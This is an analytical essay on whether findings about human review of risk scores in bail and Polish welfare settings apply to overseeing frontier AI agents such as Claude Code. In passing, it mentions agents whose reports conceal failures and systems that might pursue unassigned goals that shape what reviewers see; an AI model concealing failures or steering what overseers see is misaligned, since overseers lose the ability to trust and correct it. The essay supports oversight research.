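# Do findings about human review of risk scores apply to frontier AI?

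## The question, and how human review is measured

In human review, a person checks a machine's output or proposed action and can change or refuse it. Governments have long relied on it as a safeguard for risk scores. A risk score is a number or category that a program computes from a fixed set of facts about a person, to predict an outcome or sort people for treatment. Judges see such scores at bail hearings, welfare offices use them to allocate help, and lenders use them to grant credit. People often cite studies of these settings as evidence that reviewers merely approve the machine's output.

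Human review is now also a safeguard for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the products companies build on them. It is an open question whether the older findings about risk scores hold there. Those findings also disagree with one another. Polish caseworkers rarely changed the computer's result, while judges in Kentucky often overrode it.

### What the reviewer sees

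Polish job centres used a risk score between 2014 and 2019. A caseworker interviewed an unemployed person at a computer and chose answers from closed lists. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. Each entry earned between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a civil-society publication on technology and rights, and the program used the total to place the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The caseworker, who had just interviewed the person, could accept or change this single category. Profile II held 65% of the unemployed, profile III 33% and profile I 2%. The responsible ministry refused several times to release the scoring criteria to researchers, activists or the public, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of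 the values built into the tool.

A software developer who works with Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, reviews actions and code rather than risk scores. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, by default, Claude Code asked for approval before it ran a command or modified a file. In August 2026, the company replaced that default with an automated check on several of its plans, as announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Suppose the developer asks for a bug fix, and some steps later the agent requests permission to run "git reset --hard", a command that can destroy uncommitted work. Whether the command is harmless depends on the state of the project at that moment. When the agent has finished, the developer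 also reviews the completed code, which may run through many files.

Reviewers of frontier AI therefore deal with at least three different objects:

- An answer is text that somebody reads and may rely on, such as a summary or a piece of advice. A wrong answer does its harm when a person uses it.
- An action changes something outside the conversation, and the reviewer has to judge its consequences before it happens. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* is an experiment built from such objects.
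- A long piece of work, such as a finished program or a research report, is the product of many steps. The reviewer sees it at the end, and may have time to read only part of it.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants followed an assistant through 18 actions in one simulated day as it sorted their inbox and calendar and handled their travel. One group had to allow or deny every action. That task is much more like answering the developer's permission prompts than reading a finished program, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

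### Four measures, and two reviewers

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from what the machine recommended. Four numbers describe a reviewer's work:

- The override rate is the share of all reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the machine.
- The detection rate is the share of the machine's wrong or dangerous outputs that the reviewer stops.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of the machine's sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects.
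- The accuracy of overrides is the share of the reviewer's rejections that hit an output that really was wrong.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 outputs, 100 are wrong. Reviewer A rejects 80 of the wrong outputs and 99 sound ones. Reviewer B also rejects 179 outputs, but picks them at random, so only about two of them are likely to be wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs stopped, of 100 | 80 | about 2 |
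| Sound outputs rejected, of 9,900 | 99 | about 177 |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Detection rate | 80% | about 1.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | about 1.8% |
| Accuracy of overrides | 45% | about 1% |
| Wrong outputs among those approved | 0.2% | about 1% |

A and B have the same override rate, but A cuts the share of errors among approved outputs to a fifth of its original level, while B leaves it unchanged. A low override rate alone therefore does not prove rubber-stamping, which is approval that does not depend on whether the output is right. A rubber-stamping reviewer's detection rate equals their false-alarm rate. This is true of someone who approves everything, since both rates are zero, and it is also true of B, even though B rejected 179 outputs.

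The arithmetic behind this is short. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

override rate = *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × *F*.

When errors are rare, the second term can easily exceed the first. This is why more than half of A's overrides are mistakes even though A is a good reviewer. Whether catching 80 errors justifies A's 99 false alarms depends on the consequences of each, and a delayed code change has different consequences from a night in jail.

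The formula also implies that the detection rate can never exceed the override rate divided by the machine's error rate, *p*. If 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs had been wrong, a reviewer who made 179 overrides could have stopped at most 18% of them. A low override rate is therefore strong evidence that the reviewer missed most errors if the machine errs often, but weak evidence if errors are rare. Anyone who cites an override rate should also give the machine's error rate.

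Psychologists handle the same problem with signal detection theory, which measures how well someone can tell two things apart separately from how readily they raise the alarm. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies the theory to people who work with automated classifiers. The ability to discriminate is measured by *d′*, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate after both are converted to standard-normal scores. It is about 3.2 for A and zero for B, where zero means no ability to distinguish signal from noise. The readiness to reject is called the response criterion. A warning that makes a reviewer more suspicious of everything shifts the criterion and raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, but *d′* may not change.

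Researchers define a "hit" differently, so the same hit rate can mean different things in different papers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where language models are the overseers, counts a correctly rejected error as a hit. It also records whether the overseer named the actual fault, because a generally suspicious overseer will reject some bad outputs by accident. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which deals with human decision-makers, counts the acceptance of correct advice as a hit, and its rates cover only cases in which the advice contradicted the person's initial decision.

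The larger difficulty is that offices usually record how often staff departed from the computer's results, but seldom which results were wrong, and nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing that. Testers can instead place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases to see whether reviewers notice them. Anthropic did this with permission prompts, and 143 of 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command. This method gives a detection rate for that kind of error. To calculate *d′*, the tester must also count how often the same people refuse sound commands.

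### Automation bias

When reviewers let errors through, the usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence against it. In the classic example, a 1992 flight-simulator study, 75% of pilots followed an automated checklist's instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although cockpit instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, *Philosophy & Technology*) cites this study and sorts the experimental record into two forms of the bias.

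In weak automation bias, people follow the machine without checking readily available contrary evidence. In strong automation bias, they know the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. The philosophers treat weak bias as a form of negligence and strong bias as misplaced trust, in which people give the machine's judgment more authority than is justified.

An experiment with 120 final-year medical students illustrates the weak form. The students wrote electronic prescriptions in a simulator. In simple scenarios, compared with no computer advice, incorrect advice raised errors of commission (doing the wrong thing the system suggested) by 65.8% and errors of omission (missing something because no alert appeared) by 33.3%. This was partly because students looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong.

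For the strong form, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study of 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, alone and then with AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. Switching improved the result in 29 cases and replaced a correct evaluation with an erroneous one in the other 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Because the 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, whether or not the AI was wrong, it measures how often following the AI made a correct evaluation wrong and does not mean that the experts missed 7% of the AI's errors.

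Some of these experts may simply have been unsure of themselves, in which case deferring to a usually reliable system looks sensible. The article still counts trust as excessive when it goes beyond what the system's actual performance warrants, regardless of how confident users are in themselves. It also cites an experiment with a cooperation game, in which some participants had judged their partner very unlikely to cooperate. Only 6% of these participants cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. This is decent evidence that strong bias exists, though a cooperation game is quite different from professional review.

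Jovchevski and colleagues also limit the concept of automation bias in ways that matter a good deal for frontier AI. An error counts only if the reviewer could have recognised the contrary evidence with reasonable effort and the expertise the role requires. Errors caused by an unreasonable workload do not count, even if the evidence was available. Deference out of self-protection does not count either. In one survey, Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment tools that many of them did not consider particularly reliable, because doing so lowered their own professional risk. Researchers have also documented cases of the opposite error, "algorithm aversion", in which people reject advice from a program that outperforms them, after seeing it make a mistake.

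The same low override rate could thus come from a reviewer who never looked, one who looked and deferred, one who had no time, or one who feared the consequences of disagreeing. It could also come from a machine that was nearly always right. Training in vigilance might help the reviewer who never looked, but it would do nothing for one who had no time or feared the consequences.

### Green's survey of oversight policies

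Laws and guidelines mostly assume that the reviewer can do the job. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, sorted 41 policy documents from around the world by what they require. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, on the model of Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Seven require "meaningful" human input, but none of these defines the word precisely.

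His first criticism is that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies prescribe. He cites evidence from several fields. Reviews of automation research find that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. In experiments with predictive algorithms, people discounted accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones. Explanations increased people's trust in an algorithm's output even when the output was wrong, and one study found that showing people how a model worked made them worse at correcting its errors. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, regularly departed from risk scores, often to detain defendants who would have been released under the score. In several studies, these departures were harsher for Black defendants than for white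 defendants with the same score.

Green attributes part of the trouble to a mismatch that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than predicting unaided.

The second criticism is that if human review does not work, requiring it gives false comfort. The requirement lets agencies adopt flawed tools and shift the blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial-recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to deploy the system.

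The article is hard to fault as a survey of policy, but its conclusion about reviewers groups opposite behaviours together. London officers trusted the algorithm too much, while the judges overrode it freely. Both may be bad oversight, but only the first resembles rubber-stamping. Green also reports an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The evidence is reason not to assume that review works, but it does not establish that review always fails. Green calls the best achievable quality of human oversight an open empirical question. One promising method he mentions is asking people to commit to a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's.

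Green also criticizes using the override rate as a test. European and British data protection authorities warned in guidance that if reviewers agree with a system too often, its decisions should count as solely automated. Reviewers A and B would get the same mark under such a rule. Green's own objection is that it rewards overrides, which tend to make decisions worse. He thinks an agency that distrusts its algorithm enough to want many overrides should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

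His alternative is institutional oversight, in two stages. In the first, an agency would have to justify in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human review works. Review would be presumed ineffective until measured, so the agency would have to run experiments, initially with laypeople and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring after launch. In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the plan before use.

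### Carrying a finding from one setting to another

Green's evidence is about scores, matches and predictions, and almost all of it predates today's agents. A finding transfers to a new setting if its cause is also present there. To decide what the evidence implies for agents, the following chapters identify the cause of each finding and then look for it in the new setting.

In Poland, for example, HIIG reports that the rules made it difficult for caseworkers to change a person's category. If that is why they rarely did, their record is a poor guide to how a developer will review commands that can be refused with a keystroke. The developer may still approve bad commands, for reasons that never arose in a job centre. When a study's result could have several causes and the study doesn't separate them, the result applies only tentatively to other settings. Green notes that practitioners' responses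 to algorithms depend on the details of each institution, which is a reason for caution even when applying findings from one risk score to another.

People who doubt or expect a transfer to frontier AI usually have one or more of five proposed differences in mind:

- Complexity: the output may be pages of text or code, with no single correct answer to hold it against.
- Rationales: the system gives reasons for its output in ordinary, often fluent, language.
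- Speed: an agent can take its next steps before a person has understood the last ones.
- Volume: one reviewer may face a great many outputs or requests.
- Own goals: the system may pursue aims that its users did not give it, and these could affect what it shows a reviewer.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026), argues that generative AI and then agents have made human review steadily harder. With a conventional system, the overseer had one output to check, such as a prediction or a risk score. Generative AI replaced it with open-ended text, which may contain made-up claims that read fluently. Agents then added long chains of intermediate steps, produced faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and reports that sometimes conceal a failure. The paper also claims that oversight erodes the skills it needs, because people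 who supervise a capable system get less practice at the task itself. It describes a possible feedback loop, in which tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly and developers then train the system on those approvals.

Much of this is inference from research on earlier automation and early studies of AI users. The paper reports no new experiment comparing reviewers of scores, text and agents, but it proposes ways to check how well a given reviewer is doing. Employers could plant known errors, or track whether review time stays flat as the agent's work becomes more complex. Mitchell and colleagues concede that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the metric.

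An opposing view is that reviewers can question and test an agent's work in ways they can't with a risk score. The Polish caseworker could not ask why the profile had come out as it did, or try it on a slightly different case. A developer can ask an agent what a command will do, request a simpler version, or run the finished program to see whether it works. On this view, a longer and more complex output also offers more places to catch a mistake, and checking a colleague's work is the better comparison.

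Mitchell and colleagues partly accept a related objection, that better explanations, reasoning traces and logs will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can be wrong, that users rarely study them closely, and that experienced developers already take shortcuts such as assuming that code is correct once it passes its tests. This reply applies more to questioning than to testing. An agent's explanation of its own command comes from the system under review, so it is only as reliable as that system. A test that the developer designs and runs independently does not depend on the agent's account of itself, though it can catch only the faults that the developer thought to test for.

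## Bail: judges who often overrode the score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides on what terms the defendant may leave jail until the case ends. The judge can accept a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, demand money, or sometimes order detention outright. A demand for money amounts to detention if the defendant cannot pay. Legally, judges should impose no more than is needed to bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. Researchers therefore count a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends as pretrial misconduct. Bail is a good setting for studying human review because it is at least clear what a wrong decision would be.

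### What the score contains, and what else the judge knows

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the fixed checklist Kentucky used to score defendants from March 2011 to June 2013. Court employees known as pretrial officers answered a series of yes-or-no questions about each defendant and added up the points. Most questions concerned criminal history, such as an earlier failure to appear in court or another pending case. Others covered the current charge and the defendant's circumstances, including whether they had a verified local address and a means of support. A score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 to 24 high risk.

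The officer interviewed the defendant and, within 24 hours of booking, phoned a judge with information about the person and the alleged incident. The officer could also give the risk level, though not the points behind it. The judge then decided in a few minutes.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared the bail decisions of judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with those of a risk-scoring program. The judges get a written report. According to the 2023 working paper, it gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a missed court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. It also contains facts that the program does not use, including a detailed description of the charges and the defendant's race, gender and address. Pretrial officers can add warnings, for example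 that the defendant poses a threat to a witness, and did so in about 10% of cases. The judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which takes place by video, usually lasts less than five minutes and almost never includes a prosecutor.

In both places, then, the judge knows things that the program does not take into account, but has little time to weigh them.

### Kentucky's 2011 default

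Kentucky's jail and prison population had grown for a decade when House Bill 463 took effect in June 2011. The law made release without money bail the default for every defendant with a low or moderate risk score. It also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Judges kept the final say and could override the default if they gave a reason, but a couple of words to an officer over the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

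The default was far more lenient than existing practice. About 90% of the cases in Albright's data scored low or moderate, while judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that to match what judges were already doing, the state would have had to recommend release for scores below 4 rather than below 14.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief for the American Constitution Society, measured how often judges followed the default of releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The share of these defendants who were released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. Full compliance would have raised it to 100%. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of these defendants, and so overruled the default about two thirds of the time. Some judges followed the default in more than 70% of cases, and others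 almost never did.

Release without money bail changed more than release overall. It rose by 13 points in the months after the law took effect, according to The Intercept (2020), reporting on an article by the law professor Megan Stevenson. The gap is probably because some of the people who now left jail without paying would previously have paid bail to get out.

By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that 13-point rise had disappeared, and Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Stevenson and Doleac report that the overall release rate fell below its pre-reform level within a couple of years. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of that fall had other causes. Compliance in Kentucky fell over time, whereas people who worry about human review usually expect reviewers to become more compliant as a system grows familiar.

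This doesn't show that the judges were wrong. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* draws on more than one million criminal cases and finds that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases. The default also combined a prediction with a policy. A judge could agree that a defendant was a moderate risk and still think that moderate-risk defendants should post money bail. Kentucky's override rate includes both that judge's overrides and those of judges who thought the score was wrong.

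As in Kentucky, judges in Harris County, Texas, often departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations. *Judging Risk* reports a federal judge's finding that they did so as much as 66% of the time. Stevenson and Doleac found a similar pattern in Virginia, where a risk score for sentencing was supposed to steer low-risk, non-violent offenders away from jail and prison. The share of eligible offenders whom judges diverted fell from 34% to 33%.

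### Less blame, or a different belief

Kentucky's law still changed many decisions, and Albright used it to find out why. A recommendation could change what a judge believes about the defendant's risk. Even if that belief stays the same, the recommendation could change what happens to the judge if the decision turns out badly.

Kentucky offered an unusual chance to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of risk information. Judges already had access to the risk levels before June 2011, when a new law added a recommendation without changing how the levels were calculated. If recommendations work only by informing judges about risk, this one should have had very little effect.

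In Albright's model, a judge weighs two costs. Money bail may keep the defendant in jail, which has some cost to the judge. Release without money may end in misconduct, for which people will blame the judge. The judge demands money when

*P*(detention) × cost of detention < *P*(misconduct) × cost of blame.

Here *P*(detention) is the chance that a defendant who must post money stays in jail, and *P*(misconduct) is the chance that a defendant released without having to post money commits misconduct.

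A judge's decision can change while the judge's estimate of the risk stays the same, as an invented example shows. Suppose that half of the defendants who must post money stay in jail, and that the judge counts a detention as a loss of 1 unit and blame for a bad release as a loss of 10. For a defendant with an 8% risk of misconduct, the expected loss is 0.5 from demanding money and 0.8 from release, so the judge demands money. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. If the defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation, so the loss from blame falls to 5. The expected loss from release is then 0.4, and the judge releases the defendant while still thinking that the risk is 8%.

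Albright tested this on about 131,000 first bail decisions. High-risk cases received no recommendation, so they show what would have happened to bail without one. Compared with them, release without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases, from roughly a third of cases to about half. Judges still set money bail in the other half, so they often overrode the recommendation even though it strongly affected their decisions.

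Albright also compared cases just below the cut-off with cases just above it, which were very similar but treated differently under the law. Since the risk level changes at the same point, she subtracted the difference that already existed there before June 2011. The effect was around 40%. House Bill 463 also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which could have changed the mix of defendants, so she excluded those offences.

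Some judges may not have considered the risk levels until the law required it, and for those judges the law also brought new information. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, she concluded that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases close to the cut-off.

This is good evidence that a recommendation influences judges beyond the prediction it conveys. It is weaker evidence about blame, which Albright did not measure. Respect for the legislature could produce the same pattern. The recommendation could also change judges' beliefs about risk, since "moderate" does not tell them a probability and they might infer from the recommendation that moderate is safer than it sounds. One of Albright's checks makes this second explanation less likely. Among people who faced only misdemeanour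 charges and had no risk factors, whom any judge would have recognised as low risk, release without money still rose by about 15 points.

Judges' political incentives also fit her explanation. Stevenson and Doleac note that almost all state judges must regularly win re-election or reappointment. Voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime, but they seldom notice when a judge jails someone harmless. The recommendation gave judges some protection from blame, though evidently not enough for most of them to follow it. In New Jersey, by contrast, governors who supported bail reform appointed the judges, and the jail population fell sharply after a reform that included risk scores. That reform changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much the method of appointment mattered.

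If blame is the cause, it could also affect a reviewer checking an AI agent, since Albright's model doesn't depend on the output being a number. A reviewer whose employer has approved a system risks less personally by agreeing with it than by overruling it.

### Whether the overrides were right

The Kentucky data show how often judges overrode a recommendation, and the data from the mid-Atlantic city also show what the overrides achieved. The working paper by Angelova and colleagues covers 37,855 cases there, heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Because the program recommended detention in only about one case in six, harsh and lenient overrides were about equally common. The judges did pay attention to the program, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage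 points at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detain.

A judge may override simply because she wants to release more or fewer people than the program's designers did. To set that preference aside, the economists compared each judge with the program at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the program had released the 80% with the lowest scores. The impact of her discretion is then

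Δ = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate among the people the program would have released.

Δ measures the net effect of all of a judge's departures from the program's ranking, which the accuracy of her overrides does not. A positive Δ means that her choices about whom to release made things worse.

Calculating the second term is hard because the program would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done. The economists used the court's shift system, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. All the judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released over 95% of them and others just over 70%. A very lenient judge releases nearly everyone, so the misconduct rate among the people released is close to the rate for all defendants. The economists fitted a line through the results for all 62 judges,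 extended it to a release rate of 100%, and estimated that 14.7% of defendants would commit misconduct if all were released. They did the same for defendants below various score cut-offs to estimate the program's results at lower release rates.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the program, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though this estimate is rough (standard error of 14 points). The misconduct rate among the people the judges released was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% expected if they had released everyone. Releasing everyone would still have increased total misconduct, from roughly 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit it.

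The results barely changed when the economists counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its social cost, 91% of judges did worse than the program. These findings count against the objection that the judges were pursuing something else, such as preventing violence, and did well by that standard.

Luck does not seem to explain the differences between judges either. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for noise. Better and worse judges overrode the program about equally often, so an auditor could not have told them apart by override rates alone. The defendants for whom they overrode it also looked similar on the facts the program used. Years of experience and political affiliation made no detectable difference,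 but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

The better judges apparently differed from the weaker ones in using information that the program lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on things that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. The economists call this part of their evidence suggestive, but it implies that extra information can make an override better or worse, depending on how the reviewer uses it.

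### A trial in which the score did not beat the judge

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced contrary evidence. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on nine factors covering their age and criminal history. A fixed formula combines the scores with other information, such as the county's resources, to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data from the trial on 1,891 first arrests. Judges received the assessment in a randomly chosen half of the cases and decided the rest without it.

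When the judge did not see the assessment, the judge's decision differed from its recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate, either overall or for any racial or gender group the researchers examined.

They could establish this even though nobody knows how many of the people who received cash bail would have committed no new crime without it. Because the assignment was random, both halves should contain the same share of people who would not commit a new crime. Suppose, with invented figures, that in every 100 cases the judge released 50 such people without cash bail when the assessment was withheld and 53 when it was provided. The assessment would then have spared three people unnecessary cash bail, however many such people there were in total.

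Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the judge had always followed the recommendation. The judge would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often, with no clear reduction in the number of released people who went on to commit new crimes. The judge's actual decisions were better overall if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better, and the recommendation did not prove better at any ratio the researchers tried.

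The researchers gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions. Llama 3 is far behind current systems, it gave only yes-or-no recommendations, and no judge reviewed its output, so the result provides little evidence about human review of frontier AI.

These findings can be consistent with the mid-Atlantic results, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared the judge and the program at the same release rate, so they tested only which ranked defendants by risk more accurately. The Dane County comparison used the recommendation as it stood, including the point where the formula switched from release to cash bail. A program could rank defendants well and still do badly because its designers set that point too low. The instruments also differed, since the mid-Atlantic city had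 developed its own and updated it for its population. The Dane County figures are also provisional, covering only about 40% of the trial's cases.

Judges often overrode the scores, so the bail evidence does not support the claim that reviewers merely approve what the machine recommends. In the city with the most detailed evidence, most judges overrode the scores badly, but this may not be true everywhere. In Dane County, the judge's departures from the recommendation if anything improved decisions, and the Kentucky figures do not show which overrides were mistakes.

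### Laypeople with nothing at stake

Judges answer to voters, which makes it hard to tell poor judgment from self-protection, but experiments with laypeople remove that difficulty. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants predicted how defendants would behave if released, with a financial incentive to report their true predictions, and some of them also saw a risk score. Green and Chen tested whether people respond to the score differently depending on the defendant's race. They concluded that the case for such scores must rest on rigorous evaluation of their real-world effects, not on how well they could work in theory.

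In a second paper that year, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the same researchers varied the decision process. Some variations improved performance, but in all of them participants failed to judge the score's accuracy or their own, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. They also used the score in a biased way. Participants did not answer to voters, so fear of blame cannot explain the results. But they had no legal training and no real defendant in front of them, so the experiments show a general difficulty in judging a score's accuracy rather than how judges behave.

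### What the judge finds out afterwards

People get better at predictions when they learn how earlier ones turned out, but bail judges learn this late and only in part. A release counts as a success only if the defendant attends every hearing and avoids arrest until the case ends. The mid-Atlantic court also had about 60 judges working in rotation, so a judge may never learn what happened to a particular defendant.

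If a judge detains someone whom the program would have released, no one can observe whether that person would have caused trouble, so a mistaken detention goes unnoticed. A mistaken release, however, can lead to a new arrest and a newspaper story. A judge who learned only from visible mistakes would become steadily harsher without becoming more accurate.

Angelova and colleagues found that after hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges became more likely to detain other people whose records showed little risk. Misconduct rates did not detectably change. The single case gave these judges almost no information about the next defendant, but it was vivid, and it was the kind of feedback judges get.

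Testers cannot easily fill the gap with seeded errors, because a deliberately wrong score in a live case could lead a judge to jail a harmless person or release a dangerous one. Missing outcomes are less of an obstacle for many actions that AI agents propose. If a developer refuses a command, someone can often run it later on a copy of the project to see whether the refusal was right.

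## Welfare: caseworkers who rarely changed the result, and screeners who did

Kentucky's judges overruled the release default in most cases. Polish caseworkers, who also had the final say, changed fewer than one result in 25. But the Polish program worked mostly from answers the caseworkers had entered themselves, and they had to explain a decision only if they departed from its result, so changing fewer results doesn't mean that they trusted the machine more.

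Poland's labour ministry introduced profiling in 2014, when job centres could offer very little help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, report that in 2011 fewer than 13 in 100 registered unemployed people received a place on a labour-market programme, such as training or a subsidised job. The law gave priority to groups such as the long-term unemployed, but these groups made up around 90% of the register, so local staff chose whom to help. The ministry wanted more control over those choices but couldn't simply give orders, because the job centres belonged to local government.

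### From 24 answers to one of three profiles

The program used 24 answers about each person. It took eight from the job centre's records, including age, sex, education and length of unemployment. The caseworker supplied the other 16 in the interview. An answer or combination of answers could earn up to 8 points, and more points supposedly meant that the person was harder to employ.

The program then assigned the points to two variables, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return to the labour market". It added up the points for each variable, multiplied the sums by coefficients and compared the result with fixed cut-offs to choose one of the three profiles.

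*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes the last step more simply, with a single total out of a possible 155. More than 22 points put a person in profile II, and more than 59 in profile III. The following example is invented, but the points are real:

| Answer | Points |
| --- | --- |
| From the records: woman (1), aged 52 (5), lower-secondary education (8), out of work for over two years (6) | 20 |
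| Lives in a village far from the labour market | 5 |
| Registered mainly to get health insurance | 4 |
| Would not have registered if she had other health insurance | 4 |
| Thinks the job centre should find her work | 7 |
| Cannot say when she could start | 8 |
| Has not prepared a CV or cover letter in the past month | 4 |
| Would rather stay out of work than take a job at the minimum wage | 7 |
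| Has no reason to work apart from the income | 2 |
| **Total** | **61** |

This woman falls into profile III if all her other answers score zero. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of programmes, while those in profile III could in practice get almost none. One advantage of profile III was free health insurance with no duty to look for work.

Caseworkers could accept the result without comment, but to change it they had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. The ministry could see these records. The unemployed person could not appeal, and usually did not know which answers the caseworker had ticked, because the ministry advised staff to keep the list of options hidden.

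### Two override rates and the reasons for them

Caseworkers in Poland changed the profiling result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics in *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* puts the figure at 0.58%, based on ministry data from the first months of profiling. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that later research found a higher rate, though still below 4%.

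Caseworkers evidently knew how to change a profile, since 49.3% of them had done so at least once, although the overall rate of changes was 0.58%. They also did not think highly of the program. In an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

Caseworkers still let nearly every result stand, partly because they lacked time. In 2014, there was one caseworker for every 234 unemployed people. The average interview that December took 5.2 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds for each question the caseworker had to fill in. Most interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that staff did not ask some of the questions. Writing a justification would have taken a good part of such an interview.

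Staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change to the computer's result. Accepting the result carried no such risk. Albright suggested that Kentucky's judges faced the same imbalance, but they could justify an override with a couple of words over the phone, while in Poland the ministry's software kept the caseworker's written reasons.

In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why staff who were critical of the algorithm seldom corrected it. They attribute this partly to policy and to how the offices were run. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) adds professional and technological factors, and argues that earlier research concentrated too much on the limits of human cognition. The definition of automation bias in the opening chapter excludes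 errors caused by an unreasonable workload or by self-protection. Much of the Polish record is therefore of little use for judging whether people believe what a computer tells them.

These explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them separately. To do so, a ministry could have dropped the written justification in some offices and doubled the time staff had for each interview in others. Without such a comparison, we can't say how much each factor contributed.

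### Changing the answers instead of the result

An override rate counts only changes made after the program produces its result. Polish caseworkers also had considerable influence before then, because they decided how to record what people told them.

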